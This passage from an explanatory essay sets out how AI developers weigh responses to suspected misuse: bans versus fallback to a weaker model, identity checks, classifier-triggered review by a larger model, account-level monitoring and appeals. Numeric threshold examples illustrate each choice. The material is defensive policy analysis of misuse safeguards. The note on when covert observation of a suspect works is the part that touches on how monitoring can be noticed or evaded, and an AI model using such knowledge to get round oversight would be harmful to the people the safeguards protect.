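Each response has its own threshold because responses differ in how much they harm an innocent user and how much misuse they prevent. Suppose a ban does 1 unit of harm to an innocent user and prevents half of a misuse harm of 99 units, while a fallback to a weaker model does 0.05 units and prevents 40%. Compared with doing nothing, the fallback is worthwhile when the probability of misuse is above about 0.13%, and the ban when it is above about 2%. But if the company already has the fallback, a ban prevents only another 10% of the misuse harm and does an extra 0.95 units of harm to an innocent user, so it is worthwhile only above about 8.8%. A company that compares a ban only with doing nothing will therefore ban too many people. If the weaker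 model could itself give dangerous help, the fallback would prevent much less and the threshold for a ban would be lower.

Unlike a ban, a fallback also lets the developer keep observing a suspect. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that the developer learns how malicious users behave only if the suspect doesn't react to the change.

Verification suits the cases between clearly safe and clearly dangerous. Pauker and Kassirer found that a doctor who can order a test should do nothing when the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat at once when it is above a higher one, and test first when it is in between. For AI access, suppose L = 1, H = 99 and s = 1, and that a check imposes a burden of 0.1 on an honest user in time and trouble, wrongly rejects 10% of honest users and stops 90% of misusers. Checking is then best when the probability of misuse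 is between about 0.2% and 7.5%. Administrative burden narrows this range. If the burden rises to 0.3 and causes the check to reject 30% of honest users, checking is best only between about 0.7% and 3.9%.

Monitoring with later review excludes nobody in advance, which makes it attractive where a single misuse does limited damage or where the danger shows only in a pattern. OpenAI uses account-level reviews on GPT-5.6 to distinguish persistent malicious behavior from legitimate security work, because the two can look alike in a single conversation. In riskier cases, a classifier alarm may pause the answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation and decides whether to withhold it, so an honest user may face only a delay. Later review is a poor safeguard in biology if one answer could provide the missing step, because the company would discover the misuse only after giving the help.

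An independent appeal reduces the loss from a wrongful ban only for people who use it. Suppose a wrongful ban would last a year without an appeal and a month with one. The average loss would fall by more than 90% if every wrongly banned user appealed, but by only about 9% if one in ten did. To reduce the loss much further, the company would have to recheck bans that nobody has appealed, beginning with established accounts, whose owners probably lost the most.
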